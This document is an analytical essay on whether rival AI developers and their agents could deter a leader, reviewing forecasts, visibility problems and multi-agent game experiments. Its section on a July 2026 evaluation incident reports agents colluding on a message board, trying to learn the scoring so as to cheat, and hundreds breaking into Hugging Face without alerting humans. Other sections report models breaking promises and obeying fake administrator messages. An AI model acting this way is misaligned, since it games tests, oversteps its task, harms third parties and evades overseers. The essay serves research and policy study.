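Falling costs, by contrast, help followers catch up. At a slightly lower setting, Neon matched Carbon for less than half the price per task, three weeks after Carbon came out. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59 for $6.86 a task, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 for $15.47. A follower with a modest budget can therefore soon afford what only the richest developers could use a few weeks earlier. The leader gets the same savings, but they matter less to a developer that could already pay.

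The United States and China are probably only months apart, which Wildeford and Delaney treated as a reason to doubt that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state whose AI did all of its own research might leap ahead from a lead of that size. The public record of 2026 shows no such leap, and first place kept moving between companies while METR was measuring the acceleration. But the record consists mostly of released models, and a growing lead would show first in unreleased ones.

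### What one company can change by slowing down

Leads also determine how much a single developer can achieve by holding back. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter from July, notes that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic has decided to delay its next pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by at least six weeks, which is a small test of what happens when one company does slow down alone.

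The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much the decision would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company should have better methods by the time the run begins.

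Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, does more because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that if the leading developer waited this long with each model throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

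These figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, they are a problem for a coalition as well as for Anthropic. Sabotage that interrupted one of A's training runs for six weeks might also set A back only a few days, if A's researchers could keep working. To do more damage, the followers would have to take away the chips A uses for experiments, or keep interrupting A for months.

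Short leads also make it hard for a leader to reassure its rivals. A pause that shortens A's lead by three days is weak evidence that A doesn't want to dominate, because an ambitious developer could also pause for that long. A pause long enough to be convincing might eliminate A's lead. Lifland thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland therefore wants an agreement with China, and wants American developers to stop AI research while their government tries to negotiate one.

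### What rivals can see

Followers can't respond to a lead they don't know about. In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that this is the critical weakness of deterrence by sabotage, and most of his argument applies equally to deterrence by a coalition.

Arnold mainly argues that intelligence agencies can count chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may depend just as much on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from two American administrations in January 2025 because it needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone understands them. The work is spread across many sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying to track a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal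 its secrets, so monitoring may itself start a crisis.

Rivals can also mistake harmless projects for dangerous ones. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. False alarms like this could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that A has a dangerous secret project. The followers' spies would notice such a project 80 per cent of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Then only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be real. A follower would reasonably want more evidence before risking a war, or even an expensive embargo, and A could use the extra time.

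Hendrycks and Khoja blame poor visibility on the race itself and expect rivals to have months or years to react. They suggest that AI-assisted inspections of data centres and chips that report their location could improve visibility. They expect states to accept both measures once sabotage is a real threat.

Events since then support each side on a different point. METR's estimate of a doubled pace describes a gradual acceleration, as Hendrycks and Khoja expected, rather than a burst lasting days. But outsiders were slow to see even this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at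 its old rate. The acceleration became clear once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

Released models used to be a fairly good guide to what a developer had, but they are now less reliable. Google opened Argon and Carbon to selected users first, so for a time most people could read their scores but not test them. Other models stay inside the company that built them. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies run their own systems with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user, so they can do much more even with the same model.

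Companies' own reports are not a good substitute. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Foreign governments will struggle to agree on when to act if a company and its invited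 reviewers can't agree on whether it has reached its own threshold.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, but it creates a conflict for coalition deterrence, since the details that would let followers judge A's lead are often the ones that would help them close it. A has good commercial grounds to hide them even if it never intends to attack anyone.

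The parts of an AI programme that outsiders can see are mostly physical. Large data centres are hard to hide, and so are the power lines and cooling they need. A few suppliers also know who buys the chips. Outsiders can't see a better training method, the results of an internal test, or what a company's AI agents did overnight.

Suppose everyone knows that A has 40 per cent of the chips and four followers share the other 60, so the followers feel safe. If A secretly has methods that get 1.5 times as much out of each chip, it already matches all four combined. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that better methods cut the computing power needed by two thirds each year. At that rate, A would need a lead in methods of less than four and a half months, and satellite pictures of its data centres would not reveal it.

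Some followers can see more of a leader's work than others. A government can compel a company in its territory to hand over records, and Mowshowitz relays a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Arnold thinks China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the reverse, because security in Western companies is lax and Chinese companies work closely with their government. But anyone can examine a Chinese model once its weights are public. A coalition could in principle pool what its members know, but a government that learns something important about its own leading company may prefer to keep it secret.

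METR's visit suggests a better arrangement. Its staff saw confidential data, published their main conclusions, and kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. If every leading developer admitted evaluators on these terms, rivals could learn roughly how fast each was moving without learning its methods. The visit required the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people, but it was voluntary and took eleven weeks. At METR's own doubling time, the length of task that models can do grows by a factor of about 1.6 over that period. The result was still consistent with anything between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace.

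Of the four conditions for deterrence, the requirement that followers notice in time looks weakest at the end of 2026. The followers' combined strength is less of a worry for now, at least against a single company, because three companies are within a few points of one another and a government could shut down any of them. It is very doubtful that enough followers would act, given the historical record and the lack of any binding agreement, but even determined followers need to know when to start. Poor visibility also weakens the fourth condition. Developer A knows its own unreleased results and knows that its rivals don't. If those results are good enough, A may conclude that it could finish before its rivals had agreed on what was happening.

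## Do today's AI agents cooperate and punish?

Developer A has less chance of finishing before its rivals agree on a response if they leave that response to AI agents, which can confer within minutes. But to deter A, those agents would also have to act against it even when doing so requires a sacrifice, and A would have to expect them to.

A full test would put models from rival developers into a game with a leader, at least two followers, and a punishment that also leaves the punisher worse off. Each experiment below has only some of these features.

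### Joining in when a partner might not

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In each scenario, two copies of the same model choose at the same time, without communicating. Most scenarios follow one of three standard games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt. The table shows how often the two copies reached an outcome that was best for the pair as a whole.

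| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

The stag hunt is the closest of the three games to joint punishment, because each follower gains from punishing A only if the other does too. In the earlier example with two followers, A held back if it thought the chance of joint punishment was above two thirds. If the followers' agents punished A as often as they cooperated in these stag hunts, seven of the 15 models would deter it, but the average model would not. A real coalition could do better by planning together. When a trusted mediator recommended moves to both players, six of the models reached the best joint outcome 31 percentage points more often across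 all the games.

Promises made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which both sides lose badly if neither gives way. Among the same six models, disastrous clashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent when the players exchanged messages and to 38 per cent when they signed contracts. Models often stood firm when they expected the other side to give way. A's agents could do the same if followers tell A how much they want to avoid a fight.

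Wording also mattered a lot. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken made the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less common on average, and 15 to 30 points less common for several models. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent that cooperates after reading a story about a looming war might defect if its developer gives it a table of payoffs instead.

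*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise reports that agents tend to cooperate when the prompt describes several rounds and a game in which everyone can gain. In one of its games, firms in a market decide how much to produce. Firms that cooperate produce less and charge buyers more, so cooperation among agents isn't necessarily good for everyone else. B's agents might cooperate with A's as readily as with C's.

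### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents punish one another directly, at their own expense. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and the agents shared it equally, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, but each agent did best by giving nothing.

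Agents also chose between two groups, each with its own pool. Members of one group received another 20 tokens for sanctions. They could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one, and they kept whatever they didn't spend.

In the human experiment that inspired this game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models punished between 0.00 times (GPT-4o) and 0.88 times for every reward. Nearly all of GPT-4o's agents joined the group with sanctions but gave only 13.7 tokens on average, so they had some reason to punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B's agents gave 18.7 tokens, slightly more than people did, and relied almost entirely on rewards.

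Some models trained to reason at length contributed much less. Agents running on o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell how willing these models were to punish, because a free-rider could escape punishment by choosing the other group.

A preference for rewards could help followers keep a coalition together, as Britain's payments to its allies did against Napoleon, but someone still has to punish A. These agents also had a separate allowance for sanctions, whereas a developer that joins an embargo gives up money it could spend on research.

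In another public-goods experiment, agents contributed less when the game included a costly punishment stage. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) attributes the drop to the cost of the sanction, because labelling it a "fee" or a "deduction" didn't explain the change. One 32-billion-parameter model aimed its punishment at low contributors, but the paper draws no firm conclusion from this about larger models. Punishment deters free-riding only if it falls on free-riders, and agents can't be relied on to target them.

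### Turning against the leader

The board game Diplomacy is closer to the case of the five developers. Seven powers compete for Europe, negotiate in private, and then move their armies at the same time. No promise is binding, and everyone can see who is ahead.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The powers rated one another on a scale from ally to enemy, and relations worsened as a power gained territory. The paper is inconsistent about who rated whom. Its text describes the other powers' view of the growing one, which would look like balancing, but a caption describes the growing power's view of the others, which would show a leader becoming hostile.

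OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army while staying on good terms with the other powers, so a skilful leader may be able to grow without provoking a coalition.

Playing aggressively didn't necessarily stop a leader from winning either. When Devstral-Small played France, a more aggressive prompt raised its wins from three in ten games to nine in ten. Any opposition from the other powers was too weak or too late to prevent those wins.

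Duffy and colleagues also checked the promises that four models made as France, over eight games each. The models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of them, and it mattered what they had promised:

- to stay neutral: 10 to 30 per cent broken
- not to attack, or to help defend: 19 to 49 per cent
- to attack together: 60 to 78 per cent
- to support another power's units: 66 to 76 per cent

Joint punishment depends on the kinds of promise that the models broke most often. If three followers each had a 40 per cent chance of keeping a promise to attack A, and decided independently, all three would attack only 6 per cent of the time. A would do better by seeking promises of neutrality, which the models broke less often. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes rather than deliberate betrayals, because the models often gave invalid orders, especially when they tried to support another unit.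 Either way, a coalition partner would not get the promised help.

In a separate test, every other power began as Turkey's enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to win some of them over. Lies worked in 11 per cent of attempts, and messages posing as an administrator's commands worked in 31 per cent. Appeals to reason or fairness achieved little. Even a move from "enemy" to "unfriendly" counted as a success, and all of Turkey's opponents ran on one small model, Mistral-Small. Still, a coalition's agents would need protection from A's messages as well as from its attacks.

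### Threats and first strikes in a crisis

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models in a game much like Schelling's problem of surprise attack. In each round, the players choose whether to attack. The best outcome for a player is attacking a peaceful rival, the worst is being attacked while peaceful, and mutual peace is better than mutual attack. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times.

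| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, told that there are ten rounds | 100% |

More players made war more likely, partly because each extra player is one more that might attack. Fear also played a part. One GPT-5 agent wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". The models differed widely, with Anthropic's Sonnet starting no wars in the first two versions and GPT-5 fighting in 96 per cent of its games across all four. The game ends at the first attack, so nobody can punish the attacker. It therefore shows how agents behave without deterrence, but provides little evidence of how well deterrence would work.

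*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash could retaliate. In 21 two-player games, each side announced an intention every turn and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions matched announcements about 70 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

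These agents were clearly willing to retaliate, but this didn't deter their opponents. GPT-5.2, for example, lost all four of its games without a deadline because it was so restrained, but won six of the eight with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and didn't anticipate the change. A follower with such an agent might fail to deter A and then punish it severely.

The same model may also give different advice on the same crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation, and on 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they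 advised the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect real doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points.

Agents that punish inconsistently can still deter if the punishment is terrible enough, just as Schelling argued that even a small chance of war can deter. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for a coalition whose members must all act, because A then escapes punishment if even one agent changes its mind.

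### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that agents can act together in large numbers comes from an accident during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The evaluation used tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

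Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that those agents made mistakes.

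Support spread quickly. One agent asked for help with its impossible task on the evening of 8 July, and three hours later 53 agents had posted messages. The next morning an agent with more time left took over the first one's notes and began handing out work. Other agents divided that work further. On 11 July one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face and another reproduced it. Within hours, participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent. Newcomers often joined an existing team without much thought about whether joining would help their own task.

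Most agents wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few held back, but none of them alerted a human. One refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another kept going but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed.

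The agents' speed is encouraging for a coalition of developers. They organised themselves in less than a day, whereas followers in the earlier examples would often be too late if they took an average of ten days to respond. The agents had no pact or human organiser, although an OpenAI researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration with other agents. But the effort depended on a few coordinators. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, including the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply afterwards, though disappointing results also contributed to the fall. A first mover would probably try to disable a coalition's coordinators first.

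The incident is much weaker evidence about whether agents keep costly commitments. Most of the agents wanted the same thing and gave up little by joining, and the other side offered them nothing to leave. They also did not try to deter anyone, since Hugging Face received no threat it could have complied with.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks. When one tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another urged it to "please honor commit", and the first agent appears to have run it. But the volunteers often thought they had already lost their own chance of success. Another agent dropped a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed what the group would learn. A developer with a valuable business to protect is more like that agent than like the volunteers.

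After a case of accidental impersonation, at least 19 agents published keys so that others could check who had signed a message. A coalition can use such keys to verify who made a promise, but not to tell whether the promise will be kept. Program equilibrium is meant to solve that harder problem.

The agents were also acting together against their instructions, which is the kind of collusion that worries Duclaux and colleagues.

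### Rival models, real stakes and new releases

About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and copies can expect one another to reason alike. The followers' agents, however, would probably come from competing companies. In the tests by Cobben and colleagues, pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of copies, and most of the drop was in the scores of the most cooperative models. The drop isn't large, but the games had only two players, with no history of rivalry.

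The stakes in the experiments were tokens and imaginary territory. Agents might be more careful in a real conflict, or their owners might overrule them. Agents may also behave better when they think they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues found signs that agents suspected a test in only 0.34 per cent of the reasoning they sampled, but the written reasoning may not show every case. Knowing about a test also doesn't always improve behaviour, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation.

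New releases quickly make such results out of date. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, cooperation rose from 44 to 59 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and fell from 55 to 31 per cent in the stag hunt. Two of the 15 models were no longer available by the time Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests, and none of these experiments included the models that led the rankings in late 2026.

Prompts change behaviour so much that a developer could probably make an agent punish more reliably by instructing or training it to. But the developer could also reverse those instructions once A had moved.
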